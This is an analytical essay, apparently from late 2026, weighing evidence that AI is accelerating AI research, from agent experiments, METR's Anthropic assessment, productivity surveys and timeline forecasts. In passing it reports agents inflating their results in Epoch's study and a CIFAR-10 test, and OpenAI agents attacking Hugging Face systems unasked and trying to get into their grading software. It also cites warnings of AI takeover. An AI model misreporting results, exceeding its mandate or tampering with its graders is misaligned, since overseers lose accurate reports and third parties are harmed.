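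Kirgis and colleagues also gave the data question to GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's agent software, Codex, and it made similar mistakes. Sol spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the one it chose. But it reported its negative result honestly, as the Opus agents had. In Epoch's study, the same model inflated its results. One possible reason is that Epoch gave it a number to raise and Kirgis and colleagues did not, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

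### Ordinary research work

Most of researchers' daily work is less ambitious than inventing a method or writing a conference paper. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, covers a wider range of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks that take people much longer than the old ones, and others that are more open-ended. Some of the models' abilities continue to improve exponentially, but the models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

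The rate of improvement on METR's tasks is better established than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 if METR's estimates of human times are consistently too high or too low by as much as people typically differ from one another.

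Models also do much worse on companies' own work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from METR's benchmark with figures for real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as the time horizon for OpenAI's tasks and 41 times as long as the one for Google's. Differences in how each company chooses and times its tasks may explain part of the gap, but the gap is too large to be explained by the factor of 2.3.

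OpenAI's results are also uneven, and a simple division into engineering and judgement does not explain why. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the company's agents complete, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running a trained model. Kirgis's agents did all the engineering for two conference papers, but some of the engineering inside an AI company is still too hard for agents.

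Epoch AI also tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% when Epoch graded them by the standards it applies to people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

Epoch concluded that AI could "not yet" do its staff's jobs. Hong and colleagues describe an earlier attempt in which the Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job, and AI failed every task. Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade.

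Epoch's 11 tasks are a small sample, and Epoch studies AI rather than building it. But a separate benchmark gave a similar result on machine-learning research itself. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that five models fell below the target on 25 research challenges. The agents had 12 hours and had to develop their own experiments and measures of success.

### Judgement, noise or computing power?

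A shortage of time or computing power is the least convincing explanation for the two rejected papers. The Opus agents left most of their money unspent, and the reviewers objected to the quality of the experiments, not the number. However, Kirgis and colleagues found that letting the model reason for longer improved the papers. More time might also help with harder problems, since the original research took months and Fable was still improving its speedrun record after a week.

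Measurement noise explains more of the difference in agents' results. Agents did extremely well at speeding up code, where one measurement is nearly enough to show whether a change helped. On the noisier speedrun, the best models succeeded by measuring the noise and planning around it. The agents in the shadow experiments rejected hypotheses after tests too small to detect a real effect. Suppose an idea works, but a small test has only a 30% chance of showing it. An agent that gives up after one negative test will discard the idea 70% of the time. If it instead runs three independent tests and keeps the idea when any of them is positive, it will discard the idea only 34% of the time.

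But the agent would first have to suspect that its test was too weak, which takes judgement. The best models now seem to have much of the judgement needed to run a series of similar experiments. They are much worse at running a whole project, which requires noticing that an approach has failed, remembering that there is time to start again, and knowing what evidence would convince an expert.

The main evidence against this view is the weak-to-strong project, in which agents designed every experiment and outperformed two people. But the agents could measure their progress with a score. A better experiment would give several groups of agents the same open question, give some groups a numerical score and others a larger budget, and have experts review all the papers without knowing what each group received. If the score helped and the larger budget did not, the likely cause would be the agents'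 lack of judgement about the project.

AI could greatly speed up research even without that judgement. Anthropic suggests that choosing directions is only a single-digit percentage of the work. If people did 5% of the work and AI did the rest instantly, projects could go up to 20 times as fast, not counting the time experiments take to run. But people would also have to check the results, and if that took another 5%, the limit would fall to 10 times. Agents that inflate their results, as they did in Epoch's study and the CIFAR-10 test, slow research down by adding to this checking, even when they also find real improvements.

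### Are newer models closing the gap?

Newer models are better at running experiments. On Prime Intellect's speedrun, GPT-5.5 closed 8% of the gap to the human record and GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36%, while Claude Opus 4.8 closed 39% and Opus 5 closed 54%. Models may also be improving at work that is harder to check. Newsroom America reports that models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, by METR's standards, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That bar must be fairly low, since METR's staff did not find any of the designs useful.

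The trend for whole projects is much harder to measure. Epoch can't fairly repeat its test with SDPO, because newer models were probably trained on the paper, so each new generation must be tested on a new, unpublished result. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test Opus 5 and Fable 5 on more papers, but each paper takes an expert days to review. Companies' records of real work are mixed. According to Naam, OpenAI's internal time horizon grew between June and October, but much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's benchmark predicted.

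The failures of 2026 are also only weak evidence against a loop by 2030, because agents that will be able to run whole projects in 2028 could easily fail at them two years earlier. Suppose, for illustration, that agents had an 85% chance of failing the shadow experiments if a loop is coming by 2030, and a 97% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.88, which should lower an initial estimate of 20% to about 18%. A success would have had a ratio of 5 and raised the estimate from 20% to 56%.

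## Measurements of faster progress inside AI companies

Agents that can't finish a research project alone can still speed up the people who use them. A researcher who chooses the experiments, checks the scores and leaves the coding to agents can avoid many of the failures that Kirgis and colleagues found. Outsiders can't recreate the AI companies' research teams, which use unreleased models and enormous amounts of computing, so the evidence has to come from the companies. The most detailed study so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026.

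### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. The staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR also saw scores for unreleased models, separate figures for pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage that Mowshowitz quotes. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models.

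METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The published evidence for faster progress comes from the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They now rise about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. The index tends to rise linearly when effective compute grows exponentially, so doubling its slope corresponds to squaring the yearly growth factor of effective compute.

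The confidence interval covers only the noise within one method of analysis. When METR tried other reasonable methods, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR gives two possible reasons, but the published data can't show which is right. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later acceleration look larger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the trend for Anthropic alone could be the better guide.

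### A jump, or a late start?

Part of the acceleration may be a one-time jump from the Mythos models, which seem to be larger than Anthropic's earlier ones. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart on this assumption in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. A jump alone doesn't fit the data, but a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one fits well. If the new trend starts ten weeks later, to give staff time to make use of Mythos, it is 1.69 times as steep.

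dprkay's own guess is that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. That would be more worrying than a steady doubling, because a growing speed-up is what a self-sustaining loop would produce. With so few models on the chart, however, several different lines fit about equally well.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, raises a different doubt. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did not speed up then, but they did in late 2025, by about the same factor and just as suddenly. Nobody credits coding agents with the first acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. The second could therefore be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic would simply have reached later.

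This explanation is hard to dismiss on the public evidence. It fits METR's view that factors other than AI influenced the acceleration in late 2025. METR also had Anthropic's figures for reinforcement learning, so it could have checked the explanation, but readers can't see what it found. Future models will provide a test. If reinforcement learning is responsible, Anthropic's progress should continue at the new pace or slow down as the method reaches the limits of how far it can be scaled up. If AI assistance is responsible, OpenAI should speed up a second time, since its researchers now also rely on agents.

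| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| METR, main estimate | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Anthropic, on releasing Claude Opus 5.5 in September | At least 1.5 |
| dprkay, after allowing for a jump at Mythos | 1.6 to 1.7 |

Mowshowitz reports that an earlier estimate of about 1.7, published with one of Anthropic's small Haiku models, rose to 1.9 once METR added the newest internal models, so the case for a full doubling depends partly on models that nobody outside the company can test.

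### How much of it is AI?

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is now moving 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it the company would be moving about 1.2 times as fast.

It is much more confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That removes the most obvious alternative explanation, but others remain. Tadepalli's objection about experiment compute, which would cut AI's share to less than half, still applies. Hiring may matter too. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven Anthropic researchers whom METR quotes mentioned it, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest. Another researcher favoured a factor other than AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was.

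METR also found that AI does not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. The speed-up therefore comes mainly from people getting more done with AI's help. This agrees with the experiments outside the companies, where agents did the engineering well but managed whole projects badly.

That finding is evidence both for and against a self-sustaining loop. As long as people have to supply the important contributions, their number and working hours limit how far progress can accelerate. But if AI can double the pace of progress without making those contributions, learning to make them could add a great deal more. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The loop could still fade even if no bottleneck appears in that year, since in the growth equation ideas get harder to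 find gradually.

### What the index leaves out

The AECI covers well-specified tasks, most of which have clear answers, so it has the same weakness as the evidence from proofs and break-ins. Models could be improving twice as fast at such tasks while improving much more slowly at choosing research problems.

But this weakness matters less for the AECI than for a proof. A proof shows what a model can do, but we have to guess whether that ability carries over to AI research. A faster rise in the AECI is a result of AI research, because somebody had to find the methods that improved the models. Even if those methods help only with checkable tasks, Anthropic found them faster than before. The main risk in this reasoning is that the company may have shifted its effort towards checkable tasks, which would speed up the index but not research as a whole.

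Benchmark saturation is a second problem, because comparisons between the newest models depend on the few tests that are still difficult. Saturation alone would tend to hide an acceleration. But people design new benchmarks in response to what the latest models can do, and developers then train models with those benchmarks in mind. dprkay suggests that this cycle may make indexes like the AECI rise in straight lines whatever the underlying progress looks like.

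Naam's comparison with real work suggests how much the index could be missing. He extrapolates from benchmarks that the best models on September 1 should have succeeded at 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. His central estimates for tasks inside OpenAI and Google are about 12 minutes and 9 minutes, which makes the benchmark figure 133 and 177 times as long. Anthropic has not published comparable data, so outsiders cannot tell whether its researchers see a similar gap.

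### What Anthropic removed

The terms of the assessment let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The missing evidence might not settle the matter. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the full version, notes that the reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration were redacted. Readers therefore have to take the 80% figure on trust as an expert judgement, though they can examine the chart behind the 1.9.

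There is some reason to trust METR's finding of a substantial acceleration, because it changed the minds of people who had expected less. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find one, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. Mowshowitz also wanted fewer redactions, but accepts them if the alternative was no report, and thinks Congress should ask for the full version. Details of a cheaper training method could help competitors, but it is less clear why the public couldn't see more about, for example, how much time researchers spend on each kind of work.

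### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires the pace of progress to roughly double, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase. According to the public version of the company's August 2026 risk report, AI had sped up progress considerably, but less than twofold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97. It therefore thought the public version would have been more informative if it had put the figure at about 2.

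METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of July 15 was low. But METR thinks it is plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic had moved closer to that view. According to Cotra, it told investors in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it.

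On METR's main estimate alone, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is a little less than even. But the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects, and it requires only that AI's role be plausible. METR's 80% easily meets that requirement, and METR found no bottleneck, which gives Anthropic reason to expect a full doubling soon if it has not happened already. Anthropic has therefore probably crossed its threshold, or is so close that the difference doesn't matter in practice. The case would be much weaker if the figure of 1.4 for all developers is the right one.

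Crossing it does not show that a self-sustaining loop has begun, because a company could double its pace once and then stay there.

It is hard to say in which direction Anthropic's interests would have biased the data it supplied. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that the company invited METR in while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors may like to hear that a company is improving its product twice as fast as before. But crossing a safety threshold invites regulation, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the whole industry to slow down.

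METR takes no payment for such work and is funded by donations. However, it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyze data, and it depends on the goodwill of AI companies for access. Those ties might make METR reluctant to offend Anthropic, but its review openly criticized the wording of the August report.

### Eight times as much code

Before METR's assessment, most of the evidence for a speed-up at Anthropic was about individual productivity. Claude's share of the company's merged code rose from the low single digits in February 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026. The amount of code per engineer rose eightfold after staying flat for four years.

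The first figure is weak evidence about speed. If engineers spend as long instructing and correcting Claude as they used to spend typing, Claude can write nearly all the code without saving them any time. The eightfold figure is more informative, though even Anthropic thinks it overstates productivity.

METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to work out how large the overstatement was. Coding is only part of a researcher's job. If each piece of research always needed the same amount of thinking, meetings and analysis, people who used to spend half their time coding could at most double their output of code, however fast the coding became. An eightfold rise therefore implies that the other work limits output less strictly than that.

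The table shows a simple version of the argument. It assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that people now divide their time optimally. The elasticity measures how easily extra coding can make up for less of the other work.

| Elasticity | How much faster coding must be to produce eight times the code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 times | 2.8 |
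| 2 | 4.8 times | 2.9 |

The uplift barely changes from row to row. Kwa likewise found that every model he tried gave an uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone. He notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and that only Claude checked the mathematics.

The result is more sensitive to the assumptions about code. With an elasticity of 1, an uplift of 2.8 falls to 1.9 if coding used to take 30% of the time instead of 50%. If only half of the new code is as useful as the old, making the true rise fourfold, the uplift is 2. With both changes, it is 1.5. In a discussion of Kwa's note, one reader reports that easier coding lets their team test more product ideas, but they find good ones about as often as before. Much of the extra code at such a company would be for ideas it later drops.

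Some of Claude's work is also worth less than the time a person would have needed to do it. In April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic says that work of this kind would not otherwise have happened, so counting the fixes as four years of saved labour would exaggerate their benefit.

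Anthropic tried to avoid this problem in a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams. It asked how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic finds this plausible but thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

Anthropic's February risk report drew on an earlier survey, which METR considered weak evidence. METR noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in the survey as a no. METR still accepted the report's conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but only because other evidence, including METR's own tests, supported it.

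The company also measures how often Claude succeeds at what its staff ask. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model decides which sessions succeeded, based mainly on whether the user had to correct the agent. This method could miss mistakes that nobody noticed. Some of the increase may also come from staff learning which tasks are worth giving to Claude.

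### Trials with and without AI

A randomized trial that METR ran between February and June 2025 gives reason to doubt self-reported speedups. Experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, but afterwards they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster.

The trial is out of date as a measure of what AI can do, because it took place when coding agents were new and the models that staff at AI companies use today are far better. It is still a reason to be cautious about surveys. The developers were wrong even about whether AI had helped, so the true uplift could well be twofold or threefold when the median survey answer is fourfold. An error large enough to make no uplift look like a fourfold one is much less likely.

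METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. Many developers in this trial held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) gives two further reasons to distrust the trial's results. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who volunteered, and it could not properly measure working time for people who ran several agents at once.

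A made-up example shows how much the missing tasks can matter. Suppose AI makes half of a developer's tasks three times as fast and has no effect on the rest. If all the tasks would take equally long without AI, the true speed-up is 1.5. But if the developer keeps 40% of all the tasks out of the trial, and AI speeds up every one of those, the trial would find a speed-up of about 1.1.

The two trials do not contradict Anthropic's figures for 2026, because the first used older tools and the second probably missed the work and the people that AI helps most. But the figures still have no independent confirmation. A better trial would have to take place inside an AI company, where hardly anyone would agree to work without the models.

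### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published more than Anthropic about how its researchers use agents. In mid-August 2026, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices customers pay. OpenAI calculated that its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, although until June they had worked fewer total hours than the staff. By October the median was $2,400 a day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

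A fourfold rise in about two months means that usage doubled roughly every month. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* found the same rate for OpenAI's researchers. This pace can't last long, because after another year of it the median researcher would be using nearly $10 million worth of AI a day. These figures also measure how much computing the agents consume, so eight hours that an agent spends repeating itself without progress count the same as eight hours of useful work.

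Success rates are a more relevant measure. Between March and October, the share of delegated tasks that agents finished without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours. But the kinds of tasks also changed over those months. For example, agents that always solved 60% of routine tasks and 10% of hard ones would go from a 23% success rate to 46% without improving if routine tasks went from 26% to 72% of what researchers delegated. OpenAI acknowledges that better choices about what to delegate may explain part of the rise.

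Some of the best evidence comes from people's behavior. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, though OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot. High-level planning still made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote.

Researchers whom the company interviewed complained about the agents' judgement. They credited people with the sample of ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's agent software, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. If that account is right, AI has begun to contribute to one of the most important parts of training at OpenAI, though with people involved. This is a more direct sign of a self-improvement loop than the number of merged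 lines of code, and it would be useful to know how much those insights improved the model.

OpenAI also asked 101 people what share of their team they would give up for three months of access to the best agents. The median answer was 40%. If a team of 60 with agents is worth as much as a team of 100 without them, agents are worth a 1.7-fold increase in headcount. Under Davidson and Houlden's parameters, that is equivalent to everyone working about 1.4 times as fast, far below the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in March. The gap shows how much a survey's result depends on its wording, though people may also be reluctant to give up colleagues, even hypothetically.

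An older OpenAI figure is also modest. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that engineers who used Codex were merging about 70% more changes than those who did not. More than 92% of its technical staff had adopted Codex by then, so the few who had not were an unusual comparison group.

Google has published much less. The documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model includes data on real tasks inside the company, which Naam used for his estimate of 9 minutes. The data describe what the model can do, but they don't show how much faster Google's research is going.

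The simplest version of the calculation in the economic models makes the uplift figures comparable with METR's estimate. It assumes that labour accounts for half of software research and software for half of AI progress, and it leaves out the effect of faster progress using up the easy ideas sooner.

| Source of the figure | Uplift | Overall pace it implies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's survey about trading colleagues | 1.4 | 1.1 |
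| Inference from Anthropic's code, spring 2026 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic's poll, March 2026 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Informal reports from Anthropic's staff, autumn 2026 | 12 | 2.2 |

The uplift from AI would have to be about eightfold to account for METR's estimate of 1.9 on its own. That is twice the uplift Anthropic's researchers reported in March and two thirds of what some of them reported in the autumn. METR's estimate is therefore consistent with the researchers' reports only if AI became much more useful to them between the spring and the autumn, or if something else caused a good part of the acceleration.

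## Forecasts and expert judgement

METR's assessment of Anthropic influenced some of the best-known forecasters more than any mathematical proof or computer break-in did. Within a week of its publication, they had moved their forecast dates about a year earlier, and they now expect AI to take over AI research in 2027. Other people who read the report changed their views much less.

### What the dates refer to

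Forecasters who seem to disagree are often predicting the dates of different events. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes several of these events, including when AI gains a particular ability, when it takes over AI research, and when human decisions no longer make a difference.

The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*, uses two milestones that now recur in the debate. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists when a company would rather fire all its human researchers than have the best human researchers but no AI. A "top-expert-dominating AI" is better than top human experts at almost every task, so it could do all white-collar work.

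Reaching either milestone would not guarantee a self-sustaining loop, because ideas could still get harder to find too quickly. But a superhuman AI researcher would remove the shortage of human research labour, one of the main things that could prevent such a loop.

### The case for 2027

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They put the chance of a top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. In August, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given the superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

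They start from METR's estimates, which imply that AI alone has made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. They then use several methods to get a date:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
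| Extend the growth in uplift per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match the factor of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly well, but the methods rely heavily on data about one company. If METR overestimated the acceleration, or if Anthropic's staff overstate how much AI helps them, several of these dates would be too early. The February date is also less firm than it looks, because the model's dates got later when the forecasters added the condition that AI's contribution had been only 1.2 in May.

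The third method depends on figures that Patel (2026) cites in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from these data, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year.

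The projected date depends a good deal on the choice of curve. A straight line through 1% in February and 26% in August reaches 95% in January 2028, while the S-shaped curve usually used for the spread of a technology, fitted to the same two points, reaches it in March 2027. Neither curve accounts for which work Claude leads. METR found that AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, so the most important work may also be the last to be automated.

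Cotra goes further than Todd, writing that if the acceleration compounds, the "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. But she calls her estimate of the current uplift very uncertain, and she neither worked on METR's assessment nor saw the redacted evidence. In the economic models, a self-improvement loop can also fade even after a large uplift.

Two months before METR's report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He calls this recursive self-improvement, using the looser of his company's two senses of the term, and says it is starting across the industry. He gives no date for full self-improvement. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon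 agree* that Amodei expected AI's capabilities to be "quite scary" within six months to a year.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, worries about what happens after the speed-up. Forbes Australia quoted him telling an audience in Toronto in November that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. In a podcast that Mowshowitz summarizes, Christiano said a takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. These forecasts require AI both to become very capable quickly and to escape human control, so someone could share his view of the speed of progress and still think a takeover unlikely. Christiano fears that AI will escape control because training rewards models for high scores rather than for being helpful.

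### The case for later dates

Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody had built something close to one by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, although he expects AI to beat any video game on the Steam store by next year and to control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

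Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would move Erdil from 20% to 50%. That is a lot for a single observation, but a year of new models could easily provide that much evidence in either direction. The two men agreed that the world needs a serious plan at either probability.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that data about AI research at Anthropic can't show whether a superhuman AI researcher would quickly lead to an AI that beats experts at everything. In many fields, an AI would need data that it can't produce by itself. This is a good objection to forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive, but it doesn't apply to a self-sustaining loop of AI improvement, which needs only the abilities that improve AI.

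*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) responds to an objection from a reader who uses AI at work all day and sees nothing like the gains Patel describes. Patel himself has argued for a year and a half that a lack of basic learning abilities limits the productivity of today's models. He thinks it naive to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all white-collar work. If he is right, slow progress in ordinary offices is weak evidence about what happens in AI labs.

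Tadepalli's other main criticism is of the 12-fold productivity uplift that Anthropic's staff reported, which came from informal Slack polls that people answered with emoji reactions. On his assumptions, even if AI made each researcher only seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up frontier AI. He doubts that the researchers would agree. People might also be more willing to say they are 12 times as productive than to say they are 1,100% more productive, although the two mean the same thing.

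He prefers OpenAI's survey about trading away colleagues, from which he calculates an uplift of about 1.3. But he says the survey compared frontier AI with GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful, so it measured only the gain since that model. The uplift compared with having no AI must be larger, probably well above 1.3 but well below 12.

He also points to Google, whose newest Gemini models have roughly caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, although its published results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. He reasons that if AI assistance decided who was ahead, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. This is some evidence against one company pulling far ahead, but much weaker evidence about whether the whole industry is speeding up, because Google's researchers may also have had a great deal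 of help from AI.

Other people expect slower change for different reasons. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR published a model-based forecast of 99% automation of AI research around 2032. It predates Mythos Preview and nearly all the measurements of uplift, so it is a better guide to what a careful forecaster believed at the start of the year than to what one should believe now.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and may automate AI research. They see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks that a computer can check and its performance on open-ended tasks, and they expect people and organizations to set the pace of its effects. Their position fits a distinction in Dan Williams's *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). Belief in imminent superintelligence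 combines claims about the direction of AI with claims about its speed and scale, and a sceptic can accept the direction while disputing the rest.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

In their essay from the spring, Favaro and Clark of Anthropic avoid giving a date and describe three possible futures.

In one scenario, the trend stalls. More computing and data may not be able to produce research judgement, or chips and electricity may run short. Favaro and Clark consider this unlikely because every ability they can measure has so far followed the same rising curve. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a curve that will later flatten can look exponential until shortly before it does.

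In another scenario, AI does most of the development work while people still set directions and judge results. Favaro and Clark think their evidence points to this outcome. Companies would become far more productive, but the work that people still do would limit the overall pace.

In the remaining scenario, full recursive self-improvement, AI systems would design their successors. Anthropic calls this plausible, but expects that progress would still depend on the supply of computing power and on how quickly the systems found more efficient methods.

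The last two scenarios differ largely in research judgement, and a footnote in the essay gives a measurement of it. When the researcher had gone wrong, Claude's proposals beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. If nine in ten moments in ordinary research were of that second kind, Claude would do better than the researcher about 24% of the time. At that rate Claude would be a valuable adviser, but a company would lose a lot by letting it decide alone.

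### Do the proofs show what will happen to AI research?

Most of these forecasters put far more weight on evidence about AI research than on proofs or hacking.

| Forecast | Evidence from AI research | Evidence from mathematics or hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | METR's assessment is the biggest single influence | Mathematics enters only through benchmark indexes |
| Cotra | METR's assessment is the basis of the extrapolation | She ranks a major AI hacking incident well below it |
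| Todd | Anthropic's internal data supply the 2027 dates | He thinks agents' coding matters more than mathematics for a loop |
| Amodei | AI's role in building AI is his first concern | Hacking is a separate concern |
| Anthropic | Data on engineering and experiments support all three scenarios | Finding software flaws is an example of AI's effects on the world |
| Patel | Data from METR, OpenAI and Anthropic support the forecast | Mathematics is a preview of AI research |

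The hacking incident in Cotra's and Amodei's rows is the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. During a test, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to get into the software that graded them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar motives could take over much of the internet. He uses the attack as evidence of what more capable AI might do, and relies on other evidence for how fast AI is improving.

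Patel most clearly defends the view that progress in mathematics foreshadows progress in AI research. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. By November 13, a week before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he thought AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and possibly only months. He expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was an important reason. In 2024 models could barely solve high-school competition problems, and in the autumn of 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

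The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, takes the other side. He writes that AI is starting to automate proof, but that there is "very little evidence" that it can ask powerful questions or open up profound new fields of mathematics. On this view, proving a run of famous theorems is weak evidence that AI can direct research.

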